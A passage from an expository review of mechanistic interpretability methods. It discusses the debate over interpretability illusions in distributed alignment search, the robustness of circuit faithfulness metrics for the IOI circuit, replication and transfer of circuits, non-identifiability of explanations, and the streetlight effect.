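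However, the two tests differ slightly. Later components together read every dimension of the residual stream, so it has no strictly disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues instead counted a direction as connected if three name mover heads read it, which assumes Wang and colleagues were right about those heads. Other evidence supports this direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, and the S-inhibition heads write to it.

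In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a version of the MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. The existence of such a direction is therefore very weak evidence of what the layer has learned, since an MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream will probably have one anyway.

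### Editing facts where they are not stored

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing a model's knowledge. A method called ROME can make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by slightly changing the output matrix of one MLP layer. As Makelov and colleagues recount, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

ROME adds a rank-one matrix *ab*ᵀ to the output matrix *W*, so the layer's output for hidden activations *x* gains (*b*·*x*)*a*. A patch along *v* adds (*p*_A − *p*_B)*Wv* to the output. Both add a multiple of a fixed vector, and the multiple depends on the activation along one direction. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits with an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits almost completely failed.

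An edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the fact. This is not a defect in an editing method, since its purpose is to change the model.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Several of the researchers who developed DAS answered in Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such pathways are common but reject the word "illusion". Real inputs produce activations in only part of the available space, and there is no reason for that part to be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. A patch will therefore often involve ignored directions, even when the explanation behind it is a good one. On this view the pathways are facts about the geometry of the network, and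 a good method should find them. (Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, is also an author of the critique's later conference version, so the two camps are not far apart.)

Wu and colleagues support this with the toy network, where even the favoured direction, (0, 0, 1), seems to fail the test. Only changes along (0, 2, 1) affect the output, so the connected part of (0, 0, 1) is its projection onto that line, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along this vector, the output makes only 20% of the intended change, reaching 1.8 instead of 5.

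But the patching formula requires a unit vector, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. The following correction comes from neither paper. Along the unit vector (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), so the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The favoured direction therefore passes, but so does the illusory one, because its connected part lies along the same line. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vectors. They expect this to make the favoured direction look worse, but it restores the full effect.

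The corrected example shows that this test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in the toy network, because the network outputs a single number and therefore has only one connected direction. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 connected dimensions, so the test can give different results for different directions.

Makelov and colleagues concede that nothing in the toy network makes one description of its hidden layer the correct one. Rotating the layer's axes makes (1, 1, 0)/√2 the axis that carries the signal, while the other two axes become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The network still computes the same function. They also accept that GPT-2's MLP layer might contain two position signals that cancel out, and that the patch might disturb only one of them.

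They think this is unlikely in real models. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. Their argument also predicts an apparent signal in every MLP layer along the path, and it would be surprising if all of those layers took part, since known circuits use few components. Making the illusory direction look natural in a real transformer would also require mixing the activations of components that seem to do different jobs, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. These arguments rest on plausibility, but together with the random-weights result they make a fairly good case against reading the MLP direction as part of the model's method.

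Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. They got about the same figure in their own run and would treat it as a failure to find anything. Their earlier work with DAS had reached accuracies of around 85%. They also point out that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure is about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the preference for the right name, even if patching it alone rarely flips an answer.

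In the experiments on facts, learned directions often changed the answer, and removing the disconnected part again eliminated the effect. However, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only represent "return the other text's answer", and would probably fail on any other pair. The IOI experiment tested directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, but accuracy was low. So neither experiment showed DAS producing a false explanation that achieved high accuracy in a proper test on new examples.

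### Explanations that fit untrained networks

Later work came closer to such a case by letting the search use more flexible functions. DAS looks for a variable after rotating the activations, which is a linear operation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any invertible function instead. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a function can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer's activations can produce every possible output.

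They also tried this on Pythia models, using the hypothesis that the model tracks the order of the names in an IOI sentence. With a sufficiently flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. As with the SAE scores that random networks could match, high accuracy was not evidence that the model had learned anything. With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did.

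The non-linear maps had low accuracy on names that were not in their training data, so testing maps on held-out data may be a useful safeguard. However, Sutter and colleagues don't have a principled rule for how flexible a map should be. For now, linear maps may be flexible enough for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so.

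*Parasite Features* (2026) describes how linear maps can also imitate the variable a researcher is looking for by linking causally unrelated features. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The problem arose with linear maps more flexible than the rotations in ordinary DAS. Rotations failed to find meaningful representations in some of the harder tasks, but researchers who switch to more flexible maps for that reason increase their risk of a false match.

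### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, patching the learned direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, but replacing the entire activation reduced it by only 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that such results are common and explains how they arise. If an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

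By this reasoning, the rest of GPT-2's MLP layer would reduce the effect by about 55 percentage points, since patching the learned direction gave 46.7% and patching the whole layer gave −8%. Makelov and colleagues considered this cancellation. The arithmetic is the same whether the two signals are part of the model's method or only a by-product of how one divides the space, so it can't settle the dispute.

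It does explain which directions optimisation will find. The usual DAS objective rewards larger effects, so it favours directions with a strong counterweight elsewhere. In the toy network the intended change is 4, but a direction of roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) changes the output by 8.3 (also calculated by hand, from Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula for the maximum). In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified film reviews, and a DAS direction in the last activation before the output shifted the result three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When they changed only the objective, so that it targeted the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. They found this across fourteen models, which is good evidence that the excess comes mainly from the objective. A larger effect therefore does not show that a method has isolated a concept more cleanly.

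### Patches that produce unnatural activations

Patches can put a network into states that no real input produces, and a dormant direction is a special case of this problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured the effects of DAS, SAE reconstructions and patches that add the average difference between two classes, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

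This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But in one of Grant and colleagues' small examples, a patch changes a network's classification by activating a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input. In an extended version of the example, the same patch gives the expected answer in one context but not in another, so a researcher who tested only the first context would miss the problem.

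An unnatural state alone does not show that a patch is misleading, though. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, natural hidden values always have the form (*x*, 0, *x*), so even the patch they favour produces an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5). Grant and colleagues accept that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim, and they have no general method for identifying harmful cases. To reduce the risk, they propose adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same values of the hypothesised variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to the natural distribution without lowering accuracy.

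*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (which score a language model's answers during training), includes a check of this kind. It flags patched activations more than 2 units from the average by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each direction normally varies. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs, and "harmless" otherwise. These labels are crude, because a small effect in one context doesn't rule out a large one in another. In a normal distribution with 768 dimensions, even typical points are about 28 units from the average, so a threshold of 2 makes sense only for components with very few dimensions, or after rescaling.

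### Checks on a learned direction

The advice from both sides of the dispute, and from the later work, is mostly compatible:

- Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and checking which components write to the direction and which read it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first part of this advice, and also chooses subspaces that share little information instead of those with the largest patching effect.
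- Tanyel and Ayvaz compare every learned effect with that of patching the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training.
- Wu and colleagues want researchers to fit a direction to many examples and test it on others. The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that the test examples should include new names as well as new sentences.
- Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far a patch moves activations from their natural range, leaving aside changes that later layers ignore, and to repeat it in different contexts.

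In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers should also list the assumptions behind their causal claims and test at least one. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway. They found no section that does this in any of the ten interpretability papers they examined closely, including the one by Makelov and colleagues.

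## Circuits, their faithfulness scores and their replication

Patching one layer or one direction can show that a network uses certain information at that point, but it leaves most of the computation unexplained. To explain how a network does a whole task, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network's computational graph that they claim carries out the task. The nodes of the graph are usually attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects one node to a later node that takes its output as input.

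*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit, which performs IOI in GPT-2 Small. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups, including heads that detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads and name mover heads.

To test whether the circuit was enough, Wang and colleagues overwrote the activations outside it with averages over similar prompts that mentioned three different names, and so had no right answer. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that remained:

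faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

The circuit scored 87%. A score of 0% would mean that its output favored neither name, and a negative score would mean that it favored the wrong one. A score above 100% would mean that it favored the right name more strongly than the full model's output does. The full model always scores 100%, so a high score is informative only if the circuit is small.

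### How the score depends on the procedure

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then measured the IOI circuit again under different procedures:

- Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit's edges but overwrote whole nodes when they tested it. Overwriting individual edges instead gave substantially higher scores.
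- Resampled values, which come from one other prompt, gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges.
- The original circuit specifies the token positions at which each head matters. Scores were lower when Miller and colleagues ablated at every position instead.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. This suggests the parts outside the circuit normally weaken the model's preference for the right name, so a full explanation would have to include them.

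A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the two percentages (75% and 500%) gives 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead.

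Scores also varied widely between prompts. They were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

### Why the "true" circuit depends on the ablation

Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose computation they knew exactly, because a tool called Tracr had compiled it from a short program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head requires each character's position, which an edge from the input supplies.

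Whether this edge belongs in the circuit depends on how researchers remove it. Overwriting it with values from another text changes nothing, because the third character is third in every text, so the edge looks unnecessary. Overwriting it with zeros erases the position information and the model fails, so the edge looks essential.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) treated the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer for this model. The three search methods it tested used or approximated resampling, and all of them seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resampling as the correct answer, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

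The ablation method also affects what a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has to do. GPT-2 has to work out that a name should come next before it can pick one. With zero ablation, the circuit has to do both, while mean ablation leaves the first part in place because every prompt calls for a name. Wang and colleagues had a related problem in an early version of their work, which used averages over IOI prompts. These averages still showed that a name was repeated, though not which one, so ablating the heads that detect repetition had little effect.

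A researcher can therefore defend the choice between zeros and averages as a choice of task. They can't defend the order of averaging or the number of prompts used to compute the averages in the same way, because neither is related to what the circuit is supposed to do, yet both affected the score.

### Scores that favour the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits, which only works if better circuits score higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts, then checked how often it gave the model's answer (or, in one task, a correct answer) on 100 new prompts. Across four language-model tasks, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs,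 depending on the search method that produced them.

They also made their own candidates by swapping parts of published circuits. With resampled values, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, with an average shortfall of about 1 to 4 percentage points on the new prompts. With zeros, the results could be much worse. In the Greater-Than task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Using zeros there raised the share of pairs ranked wrongly from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the average shortfall to 25.5 points.

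The zero-ablation figure is less surprising than it looks, because the check on new prompts always used resampled values, and Miller and colleagues had already shown that zero ablation and resampling can require different circuits. The errors with resampling on both sides are harder to explain, though most seem to be small. Geng and colleagues attribute them partly to the unusual inputs that a circuit's components receive when everything around them is overwritten. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 selected errors reversed. Their check is also limited, because two circuits can give the same answers by different means.

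### Rerunning the analysis

Replicating a claimed circuit can mean rerunning the same analysis, testing the circuit on new kinds of prompts, or looking for the same mechanism with another method.

The IOI circuit replicates well. Geng and colleagues found that it gave the full model's answer on 99% of new prompts of the same kind. This is compatible with the original score of 87%, because a circuit can lose part of the margin between two names and still choose the same one.

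In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) repeated the IOI analysis on Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. Individual heads started and stopped performing steps of the algorithm. In the smallest model, one head learned to copy names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task. But the steps themselves stayed the same. For each step, the researchers divided the effect of ablating the relevant heads by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer.

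The 160-million-parameter model, however, had no heads dedicated to detecting duplicate tokens, and heads that reduce the probability of repeated words improved performance in Pythia but hurt it in GPT-2 Small. So the outline of the algorithm replicates better than the list of heads. Some components are also used in several tasks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that the IOI circuit reuses induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text.

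This is good evidence that the IOI circuit isn't specific to one model. However, all the Pythia models share an architecture and training dataset, and Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may give different results.

### Testing the circuit on new prompts

A good explanation should also predict what happens on prompts unlike the ones that suggested it. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 finds the right name by picking the one that isn't repeated, then repeating that name in an extra sentence should cause more errors. With the extra sentence, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without it. The researchers acknowledged that they could have found these examples without the circuit, but the prediction was still successful.

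Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer more systematically. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the task. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure when the circuit scored lower on a related variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than the measurement noise.

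| Task | Pairs of variants | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what one of the boxes contains. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B on questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions (where 1 matches the full model) but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

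Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. A one-way failure may also mean only that one variant needs everything the other needs, plus something extra. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task, and four of them come from IOI.

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even if it combines two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding in one dataset, the circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the edges in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits, so a researcher who thought the dataset contained a single task would have mistaken two mechanisms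 for one.

### Reaching the same mechanism by another method

Small networks that learn group multiplication should be an easy case for mechanistic interpretability. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. For example, the group S₅ contains the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and its rule combines two rearrangements by doing one after the other. The networks have one hidden layer and must output the product of two given elements.

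In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks trained on group multiplication represent each element as a matrix, multiply the matrices and read the answer from the product. Stander and colleagues recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded instead that each neuron helps rule out one set of possible answers, such as all the rearrangements that move object 2 to place 5.

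Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. In the new explanation, each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from a small set, and the matrices of the first account only rearrange the vectors in this set. This also explained why networks in the earlier results learned one four-dimensional type of matrix far more often than another. By this account, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common type but 100 for the rare one.

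To test the explanations, they turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. A good explanation should let the program guarantee high accuracy without trying every input. They trained 100 networks on S₅. The program based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. The program based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It gave no useful guarantee for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out not to fit the explanation.

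A weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the program may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But in this dispute, a successful intervention was also only weak support for the explanation behind it. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not work the way Stander's team had described, and the results were still in the same direction.

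### Many explanations for one network

One account of the group networks combined the other two, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that the evidence may fit a huge number of incompatible explanations, which is called non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

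The network contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. A search in the other direction started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the activations. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

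The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so they might have fewer explanations per task than their size suggests, but nobody can count them the same way. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

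One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, and that any explanation may be good enough if it predicts a model's behaviour and helps people control it. This is reasonable for some engineering purposes, but it means giving up the claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats non-identifiability as the deepest of four problems. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The four problems are:

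- Estimation error, where results change with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or where researchers make many comparisons without correcting for them.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim, for example when a researcher shows that a classifier can read a concept from the activations and concludes that the network computes it.

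The paper includes a small example of non-identifiability. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, and so is B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because they are the same size, but more interventions show that both are incomplete. If one sets A to 0 when the input is 1, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when B is set to 0, so only the circuit with both nodes is correct. Real models contain similar redundancy. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that compensate when others stop working.

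The paper recommends running the same analysis on null models, such as copies of the network with random weights, to catch false discoveries. If none of 20 random copies scores as high as the trained network, the *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one demonstration, classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations much better than chance, but not significantly better than they did from the activations of randomly reinitialised copies.

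This test takes little effort and is worth running, but it doesn't solve non-identifiability. A trained network could easily beat every random copy and still have 85 perfect circuits. The paper therefore also recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit, and use a wider range of interventions to narrow that set.

### The streetlight effect

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a few simple tasks. Critics compare the field to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wang and colleagues criticized their own work as "streetlight interpretability". They chose IOI largely because it was a crisp, algorithmic task, and said it was probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general.

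Researchers have continued to choose tasks that seem simple, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) explains circuits for three such tasks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list the streetlight effect, the tendency to study what is easiest, among the field's problems. They note that work on arbitrary circuits has been less successful.

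Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in a May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that modern AI systems are probably too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person could follow, and that researchers should study them from the top down instead. If so, a success on IOI is weak evidence about the rest of a model's behaviour, because researchers chose the task for being unusually easy.

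Researchers usually defend the use of simple tasks by saying that they should first test their methods where they can check the answer. Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer supports this, since nobody could have diagnosed the same problem in GPT-2, where the right circuit is unknown. This defence justifies using simple tasks to test methods, but not to estimate how much of a large model people will be able to explain.

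*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tried the methods on a more realistic problem, a 7-billion-parameter model browsing live websites. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list of available actions. Strengthening or weakening the attention heads and MLP layers that seemed responsible fixed at most 8.9% of these errors. Steering the model along a single learned direction fixed 85% of them and spoiled 7% of valid actions, but the steering lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. Aghzal and colleagues could not isolate a circuit, partly because the information the model relied on varied from case to case. In about half of the valid steps, for example, the model could still recover the right action from its own history when they corrupted the list.
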